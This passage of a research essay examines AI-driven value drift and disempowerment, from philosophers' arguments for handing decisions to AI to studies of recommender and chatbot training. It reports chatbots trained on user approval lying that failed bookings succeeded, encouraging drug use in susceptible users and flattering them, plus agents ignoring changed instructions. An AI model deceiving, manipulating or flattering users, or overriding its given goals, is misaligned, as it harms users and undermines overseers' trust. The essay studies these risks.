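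Barnett thinks both reasons could apply to AI. People and AI systems with different goals could both benefit from trading with each other. AI systems may also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. He compares them to children, whom most of us are glad to see grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. His argument covers only transfers of power through law and trade, and he objects to AI systems seizing power by force. He would also consider it bad if their lawful actions left large numbers of people destitute, though he expects a rich economy to prevent this.

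He had already complained, in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, that the paper's definition of disempowerment was too vague because it did not separate out a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. For example, if humans received all income today and later received 1% of an economy 1,000 times as large, they would be ten times as rich.

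But they might not be able to buy ten times as much of everything. If the price of land rose in step with the economy, people with ten times the income could afford only a hundredth as much land. Duvenaud expects something like this. In Wiblin's interview, he describes a long, comfortable period in which machines do the work and the economy keeps doubling, followed by a more dangerous one in which land, energy or another basic resource runs short. He imagines a small community living in luxury on an acre of land. Others come to see this as selfish, because the same acre and energy could support millions of digital minds.

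Barnett would rely on property law to protect that community, but his moral argument gives his critics some support. If AI interests count as much as human ones, and AI systems vastly outnumber humans, it is hard to explain why a few humans should keep the acre.

The comparison with the aristocracy has two other weaknesses. First, the people who gained from the aristocrats' decline had experiences, but nobody knows whether AI systems do. If they don't, wealth that passes to them may benefit no one, unless having goals is enough to make a being matter morally. Second, aristocrats could join the groups overtaking them, and some became industrialists. Barnett suggests that humans could likewise join the AIs by uploading themselves to computers, but nobody knows how to do this or whether the upload would be the same person.

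### Hanson on values that would change anyway

The economist Robin Hanson asks why people fear the values of AI more than those of their own descendants. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that this change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, a decade would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now.

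Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI, and that some of us may live to see it. They would also be more powerful than we are. He hopes they would let older people retire on their investments, but says this is far from certain in a world that changes so fast.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies the same reasoning to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his summary, they think nobody can predict what an AI will want long after its training, and almost anything it might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that this argument would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some people answered that AI would change faster or that human desires are less pliable. He replied that human culture will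 also change quickly and already makes people quite pliable.

Hanson argues that someone who fears AI only because its values would differ from ours should, to be consistent, fear our great-grandchildren for the same reason. This does not mean that he welcomes the change in values. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he discusses his essay "Beware Cultural Drift" and remarks that old people find the world has changed even in what seem to be its deepest values.

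Treating human and AI value drift alike could also lead people to worry more about their great-grandchildren. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a hypothetical in which human values drift until the future contains nothing we care about. He thinks this would be a reason to steer the values of future humans too, rather than to relax about AI. Steering need not fix today's values forever, because people could leave room for any change they would endorse on reflection. He also does not think steering amounts to brainwashing, because influencing which people come to exist does not override the values of anyone who already exists. Carlsmith admits that the idea still makes him uneasy.

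Carlsmith also doubts that past changes were as alien as Hanson suggests. If someone could explain to Aristotle, who defended slavery, why it is wrong, he might come to agree. Abolition would then be an improvement by his standards as well as ours. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI will have values like ours because companies will train it to fit into a human economy. He adds that laws may stop protecting humans once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

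Hanson is right that difference alone is a poor reason for fear. But a company chooses what to train its AI system to do, while no single organisation decides what the next generation of children will value. AI's values are therefore easier to steer than a culture's, which also gives a few people more opportunity to steer them badly.

### Danaher on the advantages of being obsolete

In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, argues that losing one's usefulness may be less tragic than it sounds. He describes human obsolescence as a mismatch between what people can do and what their society demands. For example, scientists and armies once employed "human computers" to do arithmetic. These workers became obsolete when electronic computers arrived, although they were as good at it as before.

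Danaher doubts that technology could make people obsolete at everything. People keep inventing new purposes, and they value some activities for their own sake. Machines have long beaten humans at chess, but people still enjoy the game and work hard to improve. People also do not value friendship mainly for what it produces. He thinks people could nevertheless believe they are useless at everything, as societies often encourage the elderly to do.

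Danaher gives two reasons to welcome obsolescence. The first is that the demands it removes are often bad. In his most extreme example, a fit young man in Nazi Germany would have been under great pressure to fight, while an older or weaker man might have escaped it. More commonly, people have to train for careers they do not want because they need to earn a living. Danaher also quotes the French writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who thought that old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". The second reason is that technology can bring large benefits, and its main drawback, making people obsolete, is much less serious in a culture that does not judge them by what they contribute.

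Danaher imagines a man, Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens. Albert trains for twenty years, and just as he finishes, someone builds a robot that operates far better than he can. Danaher accepts that this is bad for Albert, but thinks it would hurt less if Albert had not grown up in a culture that treats a successful career as the main route to happiness. Some people would find a life without useful work hollow, but Danaher replies that they could still master difficult skills and cooperate with others. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that people develop virtues within particular practices. A chess player can learn courage and graciousness even if the game achieves nothing outside itself.

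The philosopher Robert Sparrow is much more pessimistic. He considers a world in which people who enhance their abilities, for instance through genetic engineering, soon fall behind those who do so later. Someone who lived for 1,000 years might spend 950 of them obsolete. Danaher replies that it is worse to lose one's place to other people than to machines. Workers may support one another if their factory closes because nobody wants its product, but they are more likely to become resentful if the owner dismisses half of them for poor performance.

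Danaher's case is weakest on security. He acknowledges that the older man in Nazi Germany is better off only if the regime treats its obsolete members humanely and leaves them alone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will keep treating people well when they no longer need them. New demands could also replace the old ones. Duvenaud thinks groups campaigning for a larger share of government payments would have to argue that their way of life deserved more support than their neighbours'. Equal, unconditional payments would avoid this, but people would need enough political power to keep them equal.

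### Bentham's Bulldog on handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handoff, which means deliberately leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog wants these systems to be morally reflective, so that they consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The name is the pseudonym of a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, where Davidson works.

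He expects AI to become better than people at making decisions. Developers can aim to make a system compassionate and honest, whereas humans evolved without anyone aiming for those traits. Future systems should also be more intelligent than people, and could act quickly enough to deal with dangers that arise faster than people can respond.

Much of his argument depends on how much a moral mistake could cost. He illustrates this with population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different numbers of people. On the total view, a world in which *n* people each have welfare *u* has the value

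*V* = *n* × *u*.

Critical-level views count an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeds some level *c*, which gives

*V* = *n* × (*u* − *c*).

One world might have 1,000 people with welfare 1, and another 10 people with welfare 50. The total view values the first at 1,000 and the second at 500. If *c* is 2, the critical-level view values them at −1,000 and 480. A civilisation that spread the wrong kind of world across the galaxy could therefore lose nearly everything of value, or do great harm.

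Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which nobody deliberately pursues any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of one that follows a compromise between reasonable views. He guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a future that follows the correct view, if there is one. He thinks that if people stay in charge, they will probably produce the least valuable of these three futures, because they spend little time working out what would be best and often ignore the answer when they know it.

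If there are no moral facts, he wants AI to act like a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. A view that half of humanity would reach would get half the seats.

He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

1. *Alignment.* There is strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, either from their behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved or from research into their internal workings.
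2. *Philosophical aptitude.* They want to find out what is right, change their minds in response to evidence and sometimes reach views that people do not hold. Professional philosophers could help to judge their ability.
3. *No lock-in.* They stay willing to revise their values, and do not make them permanent without a very good reason.
4. *Coherence.* Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog says that current systems do not meet this condition.
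5. *Intelligence.* They are clever enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly cleverer than people before they receive most of them.
6. *Testing.* They have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and people have gone through a period of making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

To prevent a company or government from using handoff to seize power, he suggests acting only on plans that AI systems from several companies agree on. If handoff comes early, he would also want a legal procedure for people to take back control.

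He has several answers to the worry that handoff would disenfranchise humanity. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives. Humans could keep the solar system and let AI decide what to do with the rest of the universe, which few people have plans for. And if digital minds are possible, there could eventually be vastly more of them than humans, so he thinks keeping humans in charge would deny nearly everyone a say. He also thinks giving AI systems political rights may be one of the best ways to hand over control.

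A practical problem with that last suggestion is that digital minds are easy to copy. Whoever controls the computers could manufacture voters, so a majority of digital minds might show only who could afford the most hardware.

Duvenaud objects more simply that people who stay in control can still create a universe full of digital minds if they eventually decide it would be wonderful, so they do not need to give up control first. He calls himself a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks moral truths depend on what people value. He therefore thinks it would be very odd if humans lost power by accident and the result was something they would have endorsed.

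Bentham's Bulldog would answer that people in control would not make that choice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and he expects people to treat unwelcome advice from AI the same way. He says that letting humans overrule a much wiser system would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

But anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that Carlsen wins, whereas moral judgement has no such clear test. The philosophers who would help to test the systems disagree about the questions that the systems are supposed to settle, and an AI that was wrong but extremely persuasive might impress them as much as one that was right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could tell a moral truth from something the AI merely approves of by asking the AI, once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. The case for handoff depends on that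 assurance, but he leaves the question of how to get it to a later essay.

He also argues that people who dislike the idea of alien values have no better option. If they make today's values permanent, that would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had done the same with theirs. If they don't, values will drift until they become alien anyway. He overlooks how much the way values change matters. People who make their own decisions can try out a new value, dislike the results and go back. After handoff, they could go back only if the legal procedure for retaking control still worked and they still wanted to use it.

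### By whose standard a change counts as a loss

Whether a change counts as a loss depends partly on whose values we use to judge it. Few people today regret the decline of the aristocracy, but those who might have regretted it most are no longer alive. People who grew up in Danaher's culture of obsolescence would see it as a success, though their grandparents might see it as a disaster. Philosophers have worked on a smaller version of this problem, in which one person's values change over a lifetime.

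An obvious test is whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand. This protects people against changes they would have hated, but it assumes that they knew what they were judging. L. A. Paul questions that assumption in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Someone who has never been a parent can read about parenthood and watch friends go through it, but she cannot know what it will be like for her, or how much she will come to care about things that don't interest her now. Her disapproval beforehand may only reflect this ignorance.

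Asking for approval afterwards avoids that problem, because the person then knows what the new life is like and how she feels about it. But she judges it with values that the change has given her. In Paul's thought experiment, you are offered the chance to become a vampire, and all your friends who have accepted say that they love it, but they are judging as vampires. Carlsmith points out that if we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we had not given them other values. He proposes asking instead whether people with the *earlier* values would be glad of the change if they fully understood it and could think it over. That is a better form of approval beforehand, but someone has to work out what those people would conclude.

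Contentment can also be a way of coping with a lack of choice. Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A process the fox is unaware of has adjusted his wants to what he can get and made him feel better, though he has learned nothing about the grapes. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, and contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Danaher's advice to embrace obsolescence if it is inevitable could lead people to change their wants deliberately or without realising it.

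A stricter test requires approval from both the earlier and the later self. It rules out the vampires, unless they already approved of the change as humans. It also lets the earlier self veto any improvement she could not yet appreciate, so a slaveholder's later conversion to abolitionism would fail the test.

Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who have to decide together. Each self values the options differently, and a rational choice gives some weight to all of them. No self has a veto, but the person has to decide how much weight each one gets.

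The remaining test depends on how the change happened rather than on who approves of it. A change passes if the process was fair, which here means that nobody deceived the person and that she had real alternatives throughout. Elster gives part of the reason for requiring alternatives. If someone wants a thing and knows that she is free to have it or not, her want cannot just be an adjustment to necessity. The test leaves room for moral progress because it lets people change in ways that would have surprised or even appalled them, but it also lets them change for the worse.

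### A case: contentment with an AI companion

Suppose that a woman of thirty moves to a city where she knows nobody. She starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings, and intends to make friends once she has settled in. Ten years later she no longer wants human friendship. She finds other people tiring and unpredictable, and says that she is content. (Experiments on AI companions, which come under the evidence on behaviour, are a separate matter.)

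She would not have approved of the change beforehand, because she wanted friends and saw the companion as a stopgap. Paul would point out that she could not have known what ten years with it would be like. She does approve afterwards, so she has lost nothing by a test that requires only later approval. The change fails a test that requires approval both before and after.

A simplified version of Pettigrew's method gives a less definite answer. Suppose that at thirty she rates a life with the companion at 2 out of 10 and a life with friends at 8. At forty, after living with the companion, she rates that life at 9. Had she made friends instead, she would have rated *that* life at 8. If *w* is the weight on her earlier self, the two lives score

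companion: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
friends: 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8.

The companion scores higher only if *w* is less than one seventh. If the company improves the product until she rates her life at 10, the companion's score becomes 10 − 8*w*, which is the higher score whenever *w* is less than a quarter. So the company can change the result by changing only how much she likes her life.

The story leaves out facts needed to apply the fair-process test. In one version, the companion was honest about what it was and encouraged her to go out. A colleague kept inviting her to dinner, and she went several times before deciding that she preferred her evenings at home. In another version, the company had found that users with friends cancelled their subscriptions, so it trained the companion to sound hurt when she made plans. After a few years the invitations stopped. She says the same things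 about her life in both versions, and at thirty she would have been equally dismayed by either, so only the fair-process test distinguishes them.

A powerful persuader could get a person's approval most easily after changing her values. The more of her old values it replaced, the less basis she would have for objecting. This is the reflexivity problem applied to one person.

Approval beforehand is harder to get, but the persuader could ask for it in stages. At thirty she would refuse to give up friendship, though she might agree to spend one evening less with other people each month. A year later, when she enjoyed those evenings at home, she might agree to another. She would approve every step in advance and still end up with a life she would have refused at thirty. The persuader could also describe the future so attractively that she agreed to all of it at once. It would then have her approval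 at both ages and pass the stricter test as well. All of these tests depend on her attitudes, which a persuader is good at changing.

It cannot make a process fair just by changing what she thinks of it. An investigator could check the company's records to see what it had trained the companion to do, and could find out whether she had anyone else to talk to. Elster's work also suggests letting her meet potential friends as an experiment. If she had been like the fox, her wish for friends might return, whereas a preference based on experience of both lives should be more likely to last.

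But a clever persuader could technically pass this test too. It could tell her only truths while choosing which to mention and when. It also would not have to take away her alternatives itself if other people were making the same choice. Suppose everyone on her street has an honest companion and has freely come to prefer it. Nobody has deceived anyone, and each had neighbours to turn to when they began, but someone who moves to the street now and wants a friend will not find one among the neighbours.

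## How systems that learn what people want can change it

In one version of the companion story, someone at the company had the idea of training the companion to sound hurt. Software that learns from its users might arrive at similar behaviour by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

The result would be an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the system serving that user. If training favours such shifts whenever they raise the system's score, this provides a mechanism for the direction claim, at least for systems with a built-in target such as viewing time.

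### Why changing a user can pay

Recommender systems are programs that choose which videos, articles or products to show someone. Some developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices, receives a numerical reward for the results, such as clicks, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. If it is longer than one step, training can come to favour changing the user:

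1. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more material suits them or because people who have them click more predictably.
2. What people see affects their tastes.
3. While trying things out, the program sometimes happens to show material that moves a user towards an easier taste. Her later sessions then earn more.
4. Training gives the earlier choice some of the credit for those later rewards, so the program makes that choice more often.

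The program's developers may never notice what it has learned.

Suppose that a video service earns 0.6 a session by serving a user's present tastes. One session of material that shifts her tastes earns only 0.4, because she does not much like it yet, but each session after that earns 0.9. Over a single session, serving wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Over ten sessions the totals are

serving: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
shifting: 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5.

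Shifting her tastes is ahead after two sessions, by 1.3 to 1.2. It loses 0.2 in the first session and gains 0.3 in every later one, so its lead keeps growing. But these scores rate each session by the tastes she has at the time, so the company's figures would show only that she was enjoying the service more. If her original tastes value each later session at only 0.2, shifting is worth 0.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.2 by those tastes, compared with 6.0 for a service that left them alone.

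### Estimating shifts before they happen

Researchers had described this incentive since at least 2017. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict and limit the shifts. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item she chooses as another, *x*ₜ. Her engagement is

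*r*ₜ = *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ,

which is high when the item matches her preferences. What the system shows her also affects her next preferences, *u*ₜ₊₁. Since the formula uses only her current preferences, a system could replace all of them and still get a perfect score.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users all started in roughly the same place, and those who moved to certain parts of the circle became more predictable and so easier to engage. A system trained over a long horizon drove users towards one spot and scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a system that looked only one step ahead. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the one-step system 1.99. The one-step system also moved users, but less.

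Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up that would reveal the system's incentive to change users' preferences. They also made the simulated users tend to adopt tastes they expected the system to satisfy, like Elster's fox. The experiment therefore shows that a system can learn through training to shift users' preferences when doing so raises its reward, but not how often real users' preferences could be shifted in this way.

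Their remedy starts with a model, trained on past user records, that predicts before release how a new recommender would change people's tastes. They compare this prediction with two "safe" courses, one in which tastes stay as they were and one in which tastes change as they would if the system showed items at random. They then train the recommender to score well by users' current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes a random feed would produce. In the simulation, this raised the score by initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. They describe the loss as slight, but a company might not accept it.

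The safe courses are also rough guides. Under the first, every change of mind is suspect, and a random feed would change people in its own way. Real companies cannot observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them from choices and may get them wrong. The researchers' learned user model gave the unrestricted system a total score of 8.91, although the true total was 6.33. It still ranked that system below the restricted one.

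### Whose preferences the system should serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when its actions can change the person it serves. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning describes the possible states of the world, the actions available, how each action changes the state, and a single function that assigns rewards. They add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. In simplified notation, two possible aims are

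real-time reward: *U* = Σ *R*(θₜ, *a*ₜ)
initial reward: *U* = Σ *R*(θ₀, *a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and Σ means adding up over all steps. Real-time reward judges each action by the person's state at that moment, and initial reward judges them all by her state at the start. In the video example, shifting scores 8.5 by the first and 2.2 by the second. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly pursue real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks.

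They prove a general result for a simple case with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward without the change is lower than the average reward available after it, a system optimising real-time reward will make the change, provided its horizon is long enough for later rewards to outweigh any one-off loss. In their example, a man called Bob would rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rated each later exposure at +100, so converting him would produce a net gain from the third step.

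A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead has no incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a serious weakness in each.

| Aim | How it judges the system's actions | Main weakness |
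|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing her when that pays |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Ignores her earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Can fix her to old wants |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
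| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the system may not alter their course | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| Better for every self | Every possible version of her must do at least as well as with no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

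An assistant that optimises for a person's initial reward can even push them away from what they first wanted. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him writing after he finds he hates it.

The last aim in the table allows only inaction in Bob's case, but it may be too lax in the video example, because it compares the system with having no system at all. Suppose having no system would be worth 0 to the user both before and after the shift. The rule can then permit a shift worth 2.2 to her earlier self, even when serving her present tastes would have given her 6.0, as long as her later self prefers the shift.

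This mathematics can't be used to determine whether a shift is manipulation. The numbers in the video example would be the same if the material were outrage clips or operas that bore the viewer until she learns to follow them. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples. Deciding which shifts are acceptable requires a judgement about values, such as the tests of consent and fair process discussed earlier.

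### Training chatbots on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar effects in language models. The researchers started with safety-trained chatbots, mainly Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbots on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

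In one setting, users asked the chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In a therapy setting, some users approved of replies that encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users approved of such replies, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

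A third setting was closest to the video example. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic because they built in the good experience.

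Their remedies worked only partly. They added ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, but this did little to stop the harmful behaviour and made the chatbot look better on standard tests. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then more often talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

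The experiment used no real users, and it measured the approval the chatbot won rather than any lasting change in what people wanted. It also did not confirm the prediction about long horizons, since the researchers found no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps compared with one or two. They blame unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

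A commercial chatbot has shown a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, which the company had not intended. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users noticed the change quickly, but they might not have if it had been slower or had affected only a few of them.

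Most training on human ratings has a short horizon. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that developers collect feedback during the conversation, so models learn to win immediate approval. A system trained this way has little to gain from changing someone over months, but according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), current methods also do not penalise a gradual deterioration in users' preferences. That paper suggests feeding long-term measures, such as users' loss of skills, back into training. This could reveal slow harms, but using these measures as rewards would also lengthen the horizon, and a system might learn to change people until they scored well. Limits on what the system may do would probably be safer than rewards.

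Some developers already use longer records. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training language models directly on real conversations, using each person's long-term history as well as their latest reply. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares recommender programs by their total reward over ten turns with a simulated user whose interests depend on what came before. A higher total could come from changing the user's interests as well as from serving them better.

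### When means become ends

AI systems can also depart from the goals that people give them. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described one way this might happen, called intrinsification. An agent that repeatedly needed money or power to complete its tasks might keep seeking them even when its tasks no longer required them.

*Technical Report* looked for early signs of this. The researchers put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back to minimising emissions almost perfectly after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The drift appeared more in the models' failure to sell polluting shares from the profit phase than in what they bought.

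To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's own past replies with random text. The model drifted more as the number of random replies grew, but a single long filler message had much less effect. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than coming to value profit, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT-5.1 was the only newer model that consistently recovered after taking over a simulation from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from its goal. Several others identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the wrong shares they had inherited. In another test, the researchers changed the instructions from profit to low emissions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit when they should have switched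 to the new goal.

Later work separates several failures that a single drift score would combine. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, where the goal disappears from the text an agent is working from, from binding drift, where the goal is still there but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, adds that goals can drift when software compresses an agent's record to save space and silently loses some of it.

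These results are weak evidence of intrinsification, because an agent can forget its goal or copy old behaviour without acquiring a new goal. The investment fund experiments also tested only goals given in written instructions, and the results might differ for goals learned in training.

How companies choose targets is a clearer case of means becoming ends. A company may start by measuring approval because satisfied users suggest that its product helps them. Once it trains software to maximise approval, the software pursues approval whether or not doing so helps anyone. This is Winner's reverse adaptation applied to a machine's target. The software's goal does not have to drift, because the company substituted approval for helping users before training began.

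### Learning from people the system has changed

Regular retraining keeps a system up to date with what people want, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the new data come from people whom earlier versions have already influenced. Suppose that the video service replaces its recommender after the shift with a cautious one that optimises each session separately. The new recommender has no incentive to change the user, but it will show her the new material because she now rates it at 0.9, and so it preserves the change that its predecessor made.

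Carroll and colleagues call a stronger version of this "reward lock-in". If a system learns Bob's wishes after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest for some other reason, a system that still serves those recorded wishes will try to convert him back. Asking him again may not help, because while he remains a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more of the same, and the system would look aligned with him at every check.

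This is a toy example, and real people have friends, jobs and other sources of information that can interrupt the loop. The next section covers studies of how far AI changes people's values in practice.

### Holding people to old values

A system can also do harm by keeping people's values as they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it gradually. Because the assistant acts on that record, it pulls the user back towards values she held earlier, even as her circumstances change and different values come to suit them.

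If circumstances change at a steady rate, her values end up trailing behind by a constant distance. For a single user and assistant, the result is

lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*),

where *v* is how fast circumstances change, *w* is how quickly she learns from them, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* is how quickly it updates its record. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be *v* / *w*. The model's default settings make *α* and *λ* both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated five times as fast, it would add only 20%.

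Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, large change in circumstances. People with a weakly influential assistant adapted quickly, while those with a strongly influential one failed to adapt and kept using it. In the model, people stop relying on an assistant when its record no longer matches their values, but here both the record and the values had fallen behind the change, so they still matched. Flattery could make this worse by hiding any mismatch that did appear.

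The model assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, and counts any distance from it as a loss. That makes resistance to change harmful almost by definition. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that reminded people of their earlier values might help them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be a moral duty. They rely on mathematics and simulation, so the model shows how anchoring could work rather than how strong it is.

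There is some evidence that current AI holds on to outdated preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 leading models months of simulated conversation in which a user's preferences changed after events in her life. All 25 chose her old preference more often than random mistakes would explain. Better memory did not fix this, because she mentioned the event but never said that it had changed what she wanted. For example, someone who used to ask for quick dinners might mention a new baby, and the model would have to work out how her preferences had changed.

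Models can adapt much faster when users' reactions show what they want. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) updated a small model from users' replies alone. After 50 interactions, the updated model's answers beat the original's in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in more than 95%. But the model was learning preferences about style, such as whether someone liked short and casual answers, which are easier to infer from a reply than a change in someone's values.

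A system that learns faster is less prone to anchoring, or holding a user to preferences she has outgrown, but it is quicker to treat a shift it has caused as her new preference. Choosing how fast a system should learn requires some idea of why she changed. *HorizonBench* records the cause of every change in its simulated users' preferences. With a real user, a company may know everything its software showed her but not whether she would have changed without it.

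## Evidence on thinking, opinions and behaviour

### Real conversations with an AI assistant

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the assistant was disempowering its users. Their definition of disempowerment covers distorted beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not the user's own, and actions at odds with the user's values. They too could rarely tell from a transcript what a user's values were, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment. For example, a user who keeps asking whether her partner is a bad person, and accepts Claude's answers, may be giving up her own judgement or may already have held the same view.

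To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine technical work, and a larger model graded the rest from none to severe. On a test set that people had also graded, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human grades.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, a user described a suspicion, such as being the target of a conspiracy, and the assistant emphatically confirmed it. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

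The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Often these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). The researchers found no case in the December sample of someone taking on a value judgement that was not their own, which is the kind of harm closest to value drift. But they could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who didn't notice that their values had changed.

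With rates this low, small errors matter. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rate could also be too low, because many people who regret taking an assistant's advice never go back to tell it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot explain all of the increase. The researchers do not settle on a cause. The kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

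Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with any of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, and even to those in which they had come to believe something false. They did so far less often when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it. A company that trained on such ratings might therefore reward disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which is trained to predict the replies people will like and then used to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so the model hardly reflected the incentive in the raw ratings, but it didn't counteract it either.

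### Persuasion

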